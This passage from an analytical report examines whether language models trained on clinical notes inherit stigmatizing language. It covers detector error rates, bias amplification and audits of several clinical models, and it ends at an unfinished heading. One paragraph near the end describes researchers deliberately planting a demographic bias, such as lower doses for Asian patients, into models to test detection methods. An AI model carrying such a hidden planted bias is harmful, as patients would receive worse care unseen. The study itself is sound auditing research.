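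Unequal recall matters when developers use a detector to clean training data. Suppose a filter removes 95% of the stigmatizing sentences about one group and 85% of those about another, leaving 5% and 15%. The collection would contain much less stigmatizing language, but the ratio of stigmatizing sentences about the second group to those about the first would have tripled.

### Why most flags can be wrong

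Researchers usually test detectors on material in which a third to two-thirds of the passages are stigmatizing. The share is far lower in ordinary records. Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language* that it can be as low as 1% to 2% for some kinds of language or groups of patients.

A hypothetical collection has a million sentences, of which 2% are stigmatizing. The detector used on it has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves 95% of neutral sentences unflagged.

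| | Stigmatizing | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 49,000 | 67,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 931,000 | 933,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 67,000 flags, or about 27%, are correct. The detector wrongly flags 5% of neutral sentences, but there are 49 times as many neutral sentences as stigmatizing ones. For 90% of the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

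Sethi's results show the same effect in real notes. In the full Wisconsin collection of 288,130 notes, 0.72% were stigmatizing, and the fine-tuned detector's macro F1 fell from 0.98 on the balanced set to 0.76. Even 0.76 overstates how well it detected stigmatizing notes, because macro F1 averages the score for those notes with a nearly perfect score for neutral ones. The F1 for stigmatizing notes alone must have been about 0.52. If the detector caught nearly all of them, as it seems to have done in the balanced set, only a little over a third of the notes it flagged were stigmatizing.

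Some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct. Sethi's team counted notes with no listed term as neutral unless the detector prompted a second look. An addiction specialist reviewed 93 notes that the fine-tuned detector had apparently flagged by mistake in the MIMIC-III test and found that 10 were stigmatizing. Counting those 10 as correct would raise the share of correct flags somewhat, but not enough to make automatic deletion safe.

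In the worked example, a program that deleted every flagged sentence would remove 49,000 neutral sentences along with 18,000 stigmatizing ones, and would miss another 2,000 stigmatizing ones. These numbers are a strong argument against deleting flagged text unread. Xavier and colleagues found that their models often misclassified neutral accounts of severe illness, such as fractures or complications after surgery, as judgemental. Deletion could therefore remove much of the information about the sickest patients. Even deleting a correctly flagged sentence can lose information. For example, "Refused admission" also records that the patient went home.

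Searching for listed terms first makes the flags much more reliable. If 64% of the matches are stigmatizing, as in Harrigian's sample, about 97% of the same detector's flags would be correct. But this approach misses any stigmatizing sentence that doesn't contain a listed term.

### What detectors miss

A doctor can cast doubt on a patient's account without using a verb that signals disbelief. If the doctor in the invented note had written "Reports foot pain 9/10 but was on her phone when I walked in", the word "but" would still suggest that the woman was exaggerating. No useful lexicon could include "but", because it appears in almost every note.

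In *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes* (Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues, 2024), annotators read 1,771 whole notes instead of keyword matches. One passage they marked as questioning a patient's credibility says she "reports daily palpitations" and chest pain "but able to walk several city blocks without issue". The study's best model had an average F1 of 0.78 across six categories of language, but only 0.62 for questioning credibility, the category with the fewest examples.

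The annotators had trouble agreeing, with a score of only 0.4 before discussion. The passage about walking shows why. How far a patient can walk helps a doctor judge whether chest pain comes from the heart, so the sentence may express doubt or simply report a relevant finding. A detector can't be expected to settle cases on which trained readers disagree.

Scroggins and colleagues (2026) searched for stigmatizing language by meaning. A model converted 200 known stigmatizing passages into sets of numbers, and a program looked for the nearest matches in unlabelled notes. Of the 93 closest matches, 64 were correct. A looser threshold gave 831 matches, of which 383 were correct. The method can find new wordings, but only ones that resemble passages people have already recognized, and the researchers did not measure how many stigmatizing passages it missed.

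Omissions leave no text for a detector to flag. A detector would pass the neutral version of the invented note, even though that version gives no reason for the missing insulin. Researchers could look for a pattern across many notes, for instance by checking whether doctors record a reason for missed treatment less often for some groups than for others. That would show a difference between groups, but not which notes are at fault.

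If hospitals start to flag "frequent flyer", some writers will probably switch to euphemisms such as "well known to this department", which may mean that a patient has a rare disease or that the staff are tired of her. *Efficient Detection* also warns that doctors might leave out relevant details to avoid triggering the software.

The most serious gap in detection is false statements in neutral language. A detector trained on tone would probably miss a polite but false statement such as "enjoys wine most evenings" and flag an accurate sentence about a patient's alcohol abuse.

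### Checking a description against the rest of the record

Some false statements conflict with other information in the same file. A program could pick out claims that can be checked, look for evidence from other sources, and pass any conflict to a person. "Non-compliant with insulin" could be compared with pharmacy refills and with HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months. The appointment system might show that the clinic cancelled a visit recorded as a "no-show". Xue's annotators did something similar when they looked for misgendering within single notes.

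None of the detectors described here makes such comparisons, which are difficult for several reasons. Twenty notes that call a patient non-compliant may all repeat one doctor's remark through copy-forward, so a program that counted them as twenty confirmations would reinforce any error in it. Diagnosis codes aren't independent evidence either. Refill records don't show whether a patient took the medication she collected, and they may miss insulin she got from a relative or another pharmacy. A conflict between two entries also doesn't show which one is wrong.

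No program could check a description such as "manipulative" in this way, and child protection files contain few measurements to compare any description with. The method would also work less well for patients who rarely see a doctor, perhaps because they have no insurance, since their records contain fewer test results and refills that could show a description is false.

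## How training can pass a description from records to a model

Finding stigmatizing language in a collection of records does not show that a model trained on them will learn it. A model that describes a patient harshly may have learned to do so from hospital notes or from the web, or it may be repeating the wording of the note it was given.

*Inheritance* is a feature of a model's behaviour that would be absent if the same training records had been worded neutrally. *Amplification* is a difference between groups that is larger in a model's output than in its training text or input. *Susceptibility* is a change in a model's output caused by stigmatizing language in an input record, whatever the training data contained.

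Researchers use these words in other ways too. Huang and colleagues found that nine models recommended less intensive care after reading stigmatizing notes. They write that models "inherit" bias from such notes, but their experiment tests susceptibility. Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, calls a result amplification when the model's difference between groups runs in the opposite direction to the difference in the records. That is a reversal, and it would get a negative score from the formula that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, use for software that marks school science answers:

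amplification = gap between groups in the model's output − gap between groups in the training data

A score of zero means that the model reproduces the gap in its data.

### Two archives that differ only in tone

Imagine that a hospital has two copies of its archive with identical patients, dates and facts. One is written in the tone of the stigmatizing emergency note at the start of this report, and the other in the tone of the neutral version. A developer trains two models from the same general model, using the same continued pretraining procedure but a different copy of the archive for each.

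The developer then asks both models to finish the sentence "She has had no insulin for three weeks because she". If the model trained on the harsh archive blames the woman more often, and repeated runs rule out chance, it must have inherited this tendency from the archive's tone, because the models' training differed in no other way.

A model can be influenced by stigmatizing language in a new note even if the records it was trained on were neutral. If a developer trains one model on a neutrally worded archive and another on a harshly worded one, then shows each a neutral and a stigmatizing version of the same new note, even the first model may recommend less pain relief after the stigmatizing version. It could have learned from novels and newspapers what "claims" implies in a phrase like "claims to be in pain". The second model might react more strongly, and only that extra reaction would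 come from the harsh archive.

A model can also amplify a difference between groups when the records contain no stigmatizing language. Suppose the neutrally worded archive records missed appointments for 20% of patients in one group and 10% in another. If a model trained on it generates fictional patients and gives missed appointments to 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, it has doubled the gap from 10 to 20 percentage points.

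Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) came close to this design using novels. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, they fine-tuned the same models separately on bestsellers from each of seven decades. When Llama 3 completed a sentence about a company's chief executive, the executive was a woman in 8% of answers after training on novels from the 1950s and 22% after training on novels from the 2010s. With 50 answers per prompt, those percentages represent 4 and 11 answers, so chance could explain much of the difference, although the paper reports consistent trends in two other models. Novels from different decades also differ in plot and characters, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of tone.

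### Association between a group and a word

Training can pass a description to a model in several ways, most directly through word association. If doctors write "refused" more often in notes that describe the patient as Black, training on those notes makes the model more likely to produce "refused" near "Black", even if no sentence states that Black patients refuse treatment.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) traced this kind of association in OLMo, an open model whose developers published its training text. For 220 occupations, the researchers counted how often the job title shared a sentence with male or female words, then had the model write about people in those jobs. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words. The model's output followed the training text closely but under-represented women slightly more. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*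 (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for images. Simple counts of what appears together in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two models.

Both results are correlations. Associations with gender are easy for a model to learn because English marks gender in so many sentences about a person. A clinical note may mention race once or not at all, so a direct association with race is probably harder to learn.

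### House style

A model trained on one hospital's notes learns how that hospital writes about all its patients. If the usual phrase is "claims pain", the model may write "claims" for any patient, which implies doubt about what the patient reports. A test that compares groups of patients would not detect this, because the model would use the word equally for every group.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, show how closely a model can imitate its records. They continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 378,035 notes from US family practices. They then gave it a patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the doctor and the practice, and had it write the note. Template material, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have, made up 36% of the text it reproduced word for word from that patient's record.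 About 45% of the memorized passages occurred in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% in the notes of over 8,000 patients.

Most template text is harmless, but the same training would teach a model to repeat phrases like "poor historian" that clinicians write out of habit. Doctors' writing styles can also produce a difference between groups. At the clinic in the earlier credibility research, Black patients more often saw doctors who used doubting verbs about all their patients. A model that had learned those doctors' styles could write more sceptically whenever one of the doctors' names appeared.

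### Labels that record biased decisions

The labels used to train a model can be biased regardless of the tone of the notes. *Echoes of Biases* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a case, published by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, in which a model used the cost of patients' care to measure how much care they needed. Social and economic barriers had kept spending on Black patients below spending on equally sick White patients, so the model treated Black patients as healthier than they were.

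In the thought experiment, both archives contain the same costs and decisions, so both models would learn the same bias, and neither would learn it from the wording. The effects of wording and decisions are harder to separate when the wording influenced a decision. If a doctor read "drug-seeking" in a note and withheld a painkiller, the database records only that the patient received none. Rewriting the note years later would not change that label.

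### Tone as a shortcut for an outcome

A model trained to predict an outcome will use any feature of the text that reduces its error. Suppose patients whose notes contain "refused" return to hospital more often because some of them left before finishing treatment. The model may learn to associate the word itself with readmission. It would then predict a higher risk for a patient whose doctor writes "refused" than for one who did the same thing but whose doctor writes "declined".

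The shortcut can also lower a score. In Liu and colleagues' model that predicts death in intensive care, adding the word "black" to a note reduced the predicted risk, and the effect almost disappeared when they removed a list of stigmatizing words. A falsely low prediction could mean that nobody checks on the patient.

Wang and colleagues explain how such a shortcut can lead to amplification. In their school data, 3.76% of the answers by pupils still learning English were high-scoring, and these made up less than 1% of all answers. Training minimizes the average error, so a model can mark nearly all of these answers too low without raising that average much. It learns what a good answer looks like mainly from fluent writers, and may treat fluency as a sign of knowledge. It then marks good answers in imperfect English too low and weak answers in fluent English too high, and both errors widen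 the gap between the two groups' scores. In hospital records, the rare cases might be patients who did well after doctors called them non-compliant.

### Extra weight from copied text

Copy-forward increases how often a description appears in a model's training data. Suppose 100 patients have ten notes each, and a doctor calls five of the patients non-compliant in the first note on each. Without copying, the label appears in 5 of the 1,000 notes. If colleagues paste it into every later note on those patients, it appears in 50, although nobody has made a new judgement.

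Repeating a passage in training text can have a more than proportional effect on how often a model generates it. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in their training text about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, whereas a model that matched its data would generate it ten times as often. Repetition may not explain the whole difference, because passages that appear on many web pages, such as advertisements, may also be easier to predict than unique ones.

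In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between 1 and 50 times, then tried to extract them from four small models. Two models reproduced at least half of the items that occurred ten times, a third did so only at 50, and the fourth never reached half. The fourth model's developers had pretrained it with a method that limits how much it can learn from any single passage. There is therefore no general number of copies at which models memorize a phrase. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found some memorization after only a few copies.

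Copied clinical text may have the same effect. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the revealing, patient-specific passages their model had memorized appeared in several of that patient's notes. They take this as a sign that copying text from earlier notes into later ones increases memorization. They are probably right, but confirming it would require the same figure for passages the model did not memorize.

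Repetition also gives some patients' records more influence on a model than others. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) examined clinical text that a language model had produced from patient records, and found the most redundancy for patients with long, complex records. Clinicians tend to describe patients with several illnesses more harshly, so copying probably adds weight to the records with the harshest language. But all of this evidence concerns repeating a passage word for word. A model could memorize that one woman was "non-compliant with insulin" without becoming any more likely to apply the phrase to another patient.

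### When "refused" appears twice as often

In a hypothetical archive, 1,000 patients from Group A and 1,000 from Group B turned down a treatment. Doctors wrote "refused" for 600 patients in Group A and 300 in Group B, and "declined" for the rest. Because every patient did the same thing, the two groups' records differ only in wording.

Real records can show a similar ratio. Soetan reports that "refused" occurs 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in notes on Black patients in MIMIC-III and 7.75 times in notes on White patients. The rates for Black patients are all multiples of 1 in 13,000, which suggests a small sample of about 13,000 tokens, with about 20 uses of "refused". Unlike the invented figures, Soetan's don't show how often patients turned something down.

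A model trained on the invented archive has to give "refused" a probability, *q*, whenever it meets a Group A patient who turned down treatment. Using the error measure described earlier, its average error is:

−0.6 × ln(*q*) − 0.4 × ln(1 − *q*)

The error is 0.693 at *q* = 0.5, 0.673 at 0.6 and 0.778 at 0.8. It is lowest at exactly 0.6, the share in the records. For Group B, it is lowest at 0.3. Training therefore pushes the model towards the doctors' habits, whether or not those habits were fair.

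| Model | "Refused", Group A | "Refused", Group B | Gap (points) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the records | 60% | 30% | 30 | 0 |
| Exaggerates the difference | 75% | 25% | 50 | +20 |
| Matches the records, but always writes the more probable word | 100% | 0% | 100 | +70 |
| Group name removed, one clue left | 50% | 40% | 11 | −19 |
| Group name removed, strong clues left | 57% | 33% | 24 | −6 |
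| Group name removed, no clues left | 45% | 45% | 0 | −30 |

A model can learn how often each word is used for each group and still exaggerate the difference when it writes. If it always chooses the more probable word, every Group A patient "refused" and every Group B patient "declined". Developers often use milder settings, which favour probable words but don't always choose them. Thaler and colleagues found that such settings made little practical difference to gender in OLMo's output, so this effect may matter less than the extreme case suggests.

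The lower rows of the table show what happens if the developer deletes the group's name from every note. Suppose that 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B attend the Eastside clinic, and that the notes mention it. Doctors wrote "refused" for 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54% of patients at Eastside and 36% of the others. A model that matches these figures will write "refused" for about 50% of Group A and 40% of Group B, so more than a third of the original gap remains. If the clinic, insurance, language and medicines together identified a patient's group correctly 95% of the time, about four-fifths of the gap would remain.

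Texts that are equally good by the relevant measure can still contain strong clues to a person's group. Wang and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could separate English learners from other pupils when their answers had the same score. Given one answer from each group, it would pick out the English learner's about 79% to 83% of the time. The pupils wrote those answers themselves, whereas a doctor's note reveals a patient's group less directly. But notes also contain clinic addresses, interpreters' languages and other facts that nobody could delete without making the record less useful.

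### The argument in premises

The concern is that a model trained on records will treat the people described in them, and others like them, worse. That conclusion depends on all of the following premises.

1. **The records contain enough stigmatizing language to learn from.** The counts of hospital notes support this for several groups, although the language is usually rare. It is false for models trained only on coded events, such as Comet. It is also weaker where notes are a small part of the training text, as with Lang1, which got about 11% of its tokens from NYU Langone. And if one group really does turn down more treatment, a model that learns this has learned a fact.

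2. **The model connects the language with a kind of person.** For this, some clue to the group has to be close enough to the harsh word. The BERT model in *Hurtful Words* trained on passages of 128 and then 512 tokens. If a long discharge summary mentions the patient's race only at the top, that word and a "refused" near the end would fall into different passages. A model may then learn the vocabulary without the association.

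3. **The connection comes from the records.** General text may already contain it. *Hurtful Words* gives an example in which a model completed a sentence, adapted from a real note, about a patient who became "belligerent and violent". It sent the White patient to hospital and the Black patient to prison. The model was SciBERT, which had trained on scientific papers and had not yet seen the hospital notes. This is a single chosen example, but it shows why a biased answer from a clinical model can't be blamed on clinical records without a comparison.

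4. **Later training leaves the connection in place.** Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed OLMo 3 through these stages by asking it for stories about workers whose gender they did not state. By the last stage, the odds that it made the worker a woman were 3.14 times those of the base model, yet the stereotypes about particular jobs persisted. The base model needed a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of the change. Later training could similarly stop a model writing "claims" and leave it just as ready to doubt the patient.

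5. **The model acts on the connection.** A model may give "refused" a slightly higher probability for one group and still recommend the same treatment. The best evidence that earlier reading can affect later decisions comes from politics. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave copies of one model continued pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning text, then fine-tuned all of them on the same examples of hate speech. The copy trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 out of 100 on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the right-leaning copy. For hate speech against White people, the scores were 85.1 and 86.9. These differences are small, and the posts differed in subject as well as tone.

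6. **The changed output harms somebody.** This depends on what the institution does with it. A higher risk score might bring a patient a helpful call from a nurse, or bring a family another investigation. A doctor may also ignore the model. If she follows it, the tone of the note she has just given it could matter more than anything it inherited, and training the model on neutral records might not prevent that.

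## Tests of models trained on clinical notes

Researchers have tested clinical models by hiding words for them to fill in, comparing their accuracy across groups of patients, and altering their internal calculations. Training on hospital notes clearly changes which words a model associates with which patients. But none of the tests separates the tone of the notes from the facts in them, so the evidence that models learn stigma from that tone is still indirect.

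### Guessing a patient's sex

*Hurtful Words* reports one of the few direct before-and-after tests. Its researchers started with SciBERT, which was trained on scientific papers and had filled in "prison" as the Black patient's destination, and continued its pretraining on the MIMIC-III notes. They then gave both versions sentences adapted from notes, such as "this is a 50 yo ___ with a hx of heroin addiction" ("hx" means history), and measured the probability each version assigned to male and female words in the gap. To isolate the effect of the illness, they adjusted the scores for how probable each word was regardless of the illness.

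Before the clinical training, the scores for men and women differed significantly in two of eight topics, heart disease and mental illness, and were higher for women in both. Afterwards they differed in seven topics and were higher for men in all of them. The researchers attribute this to the notes, where men are the majority for most of the topics.

That explanation fits HIV, where 65% of the patients were men. It fits hypertension less well, because men made up 55.8% of the patients whose discharge notes mentioned hypertension and about 56% of the patients in the paper's prediction tests, so the records hardly connect hypertension with being male. For mental illness, 51.6% of the patients were women, yet the model's predictions still leaned male. The model may have learned that patients in these notes are usually men and applied this to almost any illness, which the adjustment was supposed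 to prevent. SciBERT's training text also contained little hospital shorthand, so its predictions may have been uncertain to begin with.

This is good evidence that a model learns associations from clinical notes. It is not much evidence about stigma, because the model was choosing between words like "man" and "woman" rather than between "refused" and "declined".

### Accuracy for different groups

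The same researchers used their clinical model to predict death in hospital and 28 diagnosis labels. They predicted each diagnosis label twice, once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note only. With the death prediction, this made 57 tasks. They then counted the tasks in which recall, the share of real cases the model found, differed significantly between groups.

| Group | Tasks with a significant recall gap | Tasks in which this group did better |
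|---|---|---|
| Men (compared with women) | 13 | 8 |
| English speakers (compared with others) | 7 | 2 |
| White patients | 4 | 3 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 |
| Asian patients | 8 | 5 |
| Patients on Medicare | 33 | 28 |
| Patients on Medicaid | 20 | 4 |
| Patients with private insurance | 15 | 1 |

Across 57 tasks, about three gaps would reach the usual 5% significance threshold by chance even if the groups were identical. More would reach it for race and insurance, because the researchers compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most. The figures for White and Black patients are therefore weak evidence. Many of the gaps by ethnicity and insurance remained after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

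The insurance gaps are too numerous to be chance, but age probably explains them. Medicare mostly covers people over 65, who have more illnesses. The model predicted illness significantly more often for Medicare patients in 47 of the 57 tasks, and it generally found more of their real cases and raised more false alarms. A model that had correctly learned that older people are sicker would do the same, even if their notes contained no stigmatizing language. The main results also include no matching figures for SciBERT, so they don't show whether the hospital notes caused any of the gaps.

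The researchers tried to stop the model from storing patients' sex. During pretraining, a second network predicted the sex from the model's internal representations, and the training procedure rewarded the model when the prediction was wrong. The number of recall gaps between men and women fell only from 13 to 9, and a new classifier could still recover the sex from the finished model.

### Race in notes that don't mention it

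In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model can predict a patient's race from clinical notes with every explicit mention of race removed. They used nursing notes on 28,032 patients from MIMIC-III, in Boston, and 29,807 patients at Columbia University's hospital in New York, all recorded as Black or White. They removed words such as "African-American" and "Caucasian" from both sets, and neighbourhoods and area codes from the New York notes. Their best model would still rate a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient 83% of the time in Boston and 78% in New York.

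Many of the clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease. Others reflected what nurses noticed or chose to write down. "Pale", "reddened" and "bruising" pointed to a White patient, possibly because nurses overlook these signs on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients.

Judgemental words were among the clues to a patient's race, but most were weak. "Demanding" appeared in the New York notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. "Difficult" appeared in the Boston notes of 27.9% of Black patients and 24.9% of White patients, partly in phrases like "difficult stick", meaning a vein is hard to find. Praise could also affect predictions. After fine-tuning on the notes, SciBERT predicted that one patient was Black, but its prediction changed to White when the researchers added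 that the family was "loving and caring".

When Adam and colleagues removed the 25 words most predictive of each race, the best model still ranked 73% of pairs correctly. Deleting stigmatizing words from a collection would therefore not prevent a model trained on it from predicting patients' race.

The paper also reports that 42 physicians, shown ten of the redacted Boston notes, guessed the patient's race correctly only 54% of the time. It concludes that doctors can't detect what the model detects. That is probably true, but the comparison is unfair to the doctors. The researchers had picked four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two for which its prediction was uncertain, so the model would have scored 40–60% on the same ten.

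To test how a model might use such clues, the team simulated biased treatment decisions. They took 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults from MIMIC-III and randomly assigned half of them a condition that called for treatment. They then labeled a larger share of eligible White patients than of eligible Black patients as treated, and trained a model to predict treatment from the redacted notes and the condition. The model recommended treatment less often for Black patients, by about 3 percentage points when the simulated gap was 10 points and by nearly 10 points when it was 30.

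Deleting race left about a third of the bias in place, similar to the earlier invented example in which the notes still named a clinic. Unlike Liu and colleagues' mortality model, which responded to the word "black", this model had no such word in its input. It was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model, and the bias was in the invented decisions. The experiment shows how biased labels can still affect a model after redaction, but it doesn't test whether a model learns to disparage people from the way nurses write.

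### When a model disagrees with its training notes

Soetan reports that ClinicalBERT is usually less likely to predict "refused" for the patients whose notes contain the word most often. The opposite would be expected if the model had simply learned the word patterns in its training notes.

The audit used 98 sentences from MIMIC-III and inserted a description of the patient into each, covering men and women in four racial groups. One sentence became "The black male patient requested not to unwrap". Soetan then hid a target word, here "requested", and recorded how probable ClinicalBERT considered it for each of the eight groups. White men were the reference group. The audit compares two differences:

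disparity in the model = P(word | group) − P(word | White men)

disparity in the notes = rate of the word in the group's notes − rate in White patients' notes

The rates are in uses per 10,000 tokens. For words about behaviour and compliance, the audit uses log probabilities. If one difference is positive and the other negative, Soetan counts the finding as a contradiction.

By this count, 21 of 32 statistically significant findings (65.6%) were contradictions, including 12 of 15 for Black patients, 6 of 8 for Hispanic patients and 3 of 9 for Asian patients. ClinicalBERT gave "requested", "agreed" and "declined" lower probabilities for Black men and women than for White men, and gave "refused" a lower probability for Black women, although all four words were more common in Black patients' notes. Soetan concludes that the model generates most of its bias rather than inheriting it from the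 training data, and that rebalancing the data is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The number 32 is hard to reconcile with the 17 significant results listed in the rest of the paper. It seems to include comparisons that were not significant, such as those for "cooperative", and 12 that the paper never shows. One of the 17 results concerns White women, for whom there is no separate rate in the notes. Of the other 16, 13 are contradictions, so correcting the count strengthens Soetan's pattern.

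The word counts weaken it much more. The published rates imply samples of about 89,000 tokens on White patients, 2,400 on Hispanic patients and 2,100 on Asian patients, in addition to the roughly 13,000 on Black patients. Eight of the 13 contradictions depend on a difference of roughly one occurrence or less. For example, "agitated" seems to occur six times in the Black patients' sample, and at the White patients' rate it would occur 5.7 times. The paper also gives conflicting rates for "compliance". In the main table the word is more common in Black patients' notes (7.69 against 5.17), but in an appendix it is more common in White patients' notes (8.21 against 6.43). Using the appendix rates would turn that contradiction into an agreement.

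The statistical significance of the results also seems overstated. Soetan reports that all 17 results remained significant after a correction for running many tests. The weakest have a p-value of 0.050, which could remain significant after that correction only if every test had been significant. The paper mentions at least two that were not. If the audit compared every target word across seven groups, it ran about 120 tests, and only three results would remain significant: the lower probabilities of "requested" for Black men and Black women, and of "agreed" for Black women.

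Better counts would not fully fix the comparison. The rates cover all notes on patients whom the hospital recorded as Black, but ClinicalBERT never had access to the race field and could detect race only from nearby text. Soetan acknowledges that a word's rate across whole notes also differs from how often it fits a particular sentence.

A contradiction, which is a reversal rather than an amplification, also does not show that the model generated the bias, because the pattern could come from earlier training. Soetan ran only ClinicalBERT, not the models it was built from. The version in the audit began as BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, and was then trained on biomedical papers and finally on hospital notes. Anyone can download both earlier models and run the same 98 sentences through them. If plain BERT already assigned "requested" a lower probability for Black patients,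 the bias would come from general text, and training on hospital notes would only have failed to correct it.

### Before and after medical training

Larger models allow more comparisons of this kind, although most of their medical versions were not trained on real patient notes. *CLIMB* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) measured how unevenly models associate diagnoses with first names typical of eight groups defined by race and sex. A score of zero means that a model gives every group's names the same probability. The scores exclude diagnoses that only one sex can have.

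| General model | Score | Medical version | Score | Medical training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 0.29 | BioMistral | 0.32 | Biomedical articles |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.77 | Meditron | 0.20 | Biomedical articles |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.77 | Asclepius | 0.67 | Questions and answers based on published case reports |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.36 | OpenBioLLM | 0.55 | Medical instructions and rankings |

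Two medical versions were more even than the general model and two were less even, so medical training does not consistently make models more or less even. Part of Meditron's improvement may also come from the comparison model's chat training rather than its own medical training, because Meditron's developers started from the plain Llama 2 model.

The same study changed the sex, ethnicity or insurance in 199 MIMIC-IV records of White men and checked whether the models still found the right diagnoses. The medical versions seemed more sensitive to these changes, but the results were not statistically significant, and some of these models could barely do the task. OpenBioLLM, for example, originally had a recall of only about 5%, and lost 95% of that when the study changed the patient's sex to female.

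Balancing the training text doesn't guarantee an unbiased model. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on medical journal cases they had balanced by sex and ethnicity. This reduced some biases but introduced others, particularly between ethnic groups.

The most informative study of a large generative model trained on real records is *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to predict the triage scores that staff at Bordeaux University Hospital had given emergency patients to rate how urgently they needed care. A second model then rewrote each test record with the patient's sex swapped. The female version of a record was 1.1 percentage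 points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent score. When the researchers repeated the work on MIMIC-IV, the difference was 2.2 points. The average shift in Bordeaux was about a hundredth of a level on a five-level scale, which the researchers consider unlikely to matter for any one patient.

They then retrained the model on MIMIC-IV records after removing the sex field and replacing gendered words with neutral ones. The average difference between men's and women's predicted scores fell from 0.033 levels to 0.0005, with no loss of accuracy. It is a little surprising that removing the explicit signs of sex was enough, since Adam and colleagues had found that race remains detectable after redaction. Perhaps the remaining clues to sex were too weak to sustain even this small gap.

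Guerra-Adames and colleagues also trained a smaller model from scratch on the Bordeaux records alone. It showed about as much sex bias as Mistral NeMo on one measure and somewhat less on another. This suggests that most of the bias came from the triage records rather than from general text, although the two models also differ in size and design.

Still, the experiment neutralized the patient's sex and did not change the tone of the notes. Staff decided the scores, so the model may have learned the bias from those labels and not from the wording. The retrained model was apparently also tested on neutralized records, so the gap could have closed because of the test records rather than what the model had learned.

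Rewriting text for a counterfactual test may itself change a model's predictions. When the team changed only the sex markers, the predictions shifted towards greater urgency by 10 to 12 points, whether the change was from male to female or from female to male. This can't be an effect of sex, because the shift was in the same direction in both cases. It was also about ten times as large as the difference the researchers were trying to measure.

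### Looking inside a model

The tests so far examine only a model's inputs and outputs. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, instead looked for where a model stores a patient's sex and race. They used an instruction-tuned version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters. When asked to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, the model made 94% of them women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the US.

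The researchers used activation patching, which copies numbers from one run of a model into another. They ran OLMo on the sentence "The patient is Male" and saved the numbers that one layer calculated for the last word. They then inserted those numbers into the same layer while the model processed the request to invent a patient with multiple sclerosis. When they at least doubled the numbers, every invented patient was a man, and in the example they print, the rest of the medical history stayed much the same. Numbers taken from the word "prostate" had the same effect.

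Patching a single layer in the middle of the model was enough to change the patient's sex. Information about race was spread across more layers. Patching affected it in both early and middle layers, and worked best when the researchers patched several neighbouring layers at once.

They also used patching to test how gender affects a model's judgment of depression risk. They removed the gendered words from 1,000 MIMIC-IV hospital summaries of women with anxiety and asked OLMo whether each patient was at risk of depression. It answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the "female" numbers inserted than with the "male" ones. In a separate test, it answered yes about 8 points more often with "Black" than with "White", but this gap varied a lot with the wording of the question. Doctors diagnose depression more often in women, so part of the gender gap may reflect actual diagnosis rates.

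OLMo is a general-purpose model with no dedicated clinical training, and it received the MIMIC summaries only as input, so these associations probably came from general text. Patching the same model before and after training on notes could show whether the notes strengthened an existing association or added a new one. Ahsan and colleagues studied a single model, so they could not make that comparison.

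Methods like this also need to be tested on models with a known bias. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in models, one of which was to choose lower doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator then tried to identify the biases. It did better on models whose training had left their general abilities and writing style intact, so a failure to find bias in a badly trained model is weak evidence that the model has none. The study also confirms that fine-tuning can install a demographic bias, but it used exam questions chosen to teach the bias, which are a much more concentrated source of it than a collection of ordinary notes would be.

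### An experiment that would show inheritance

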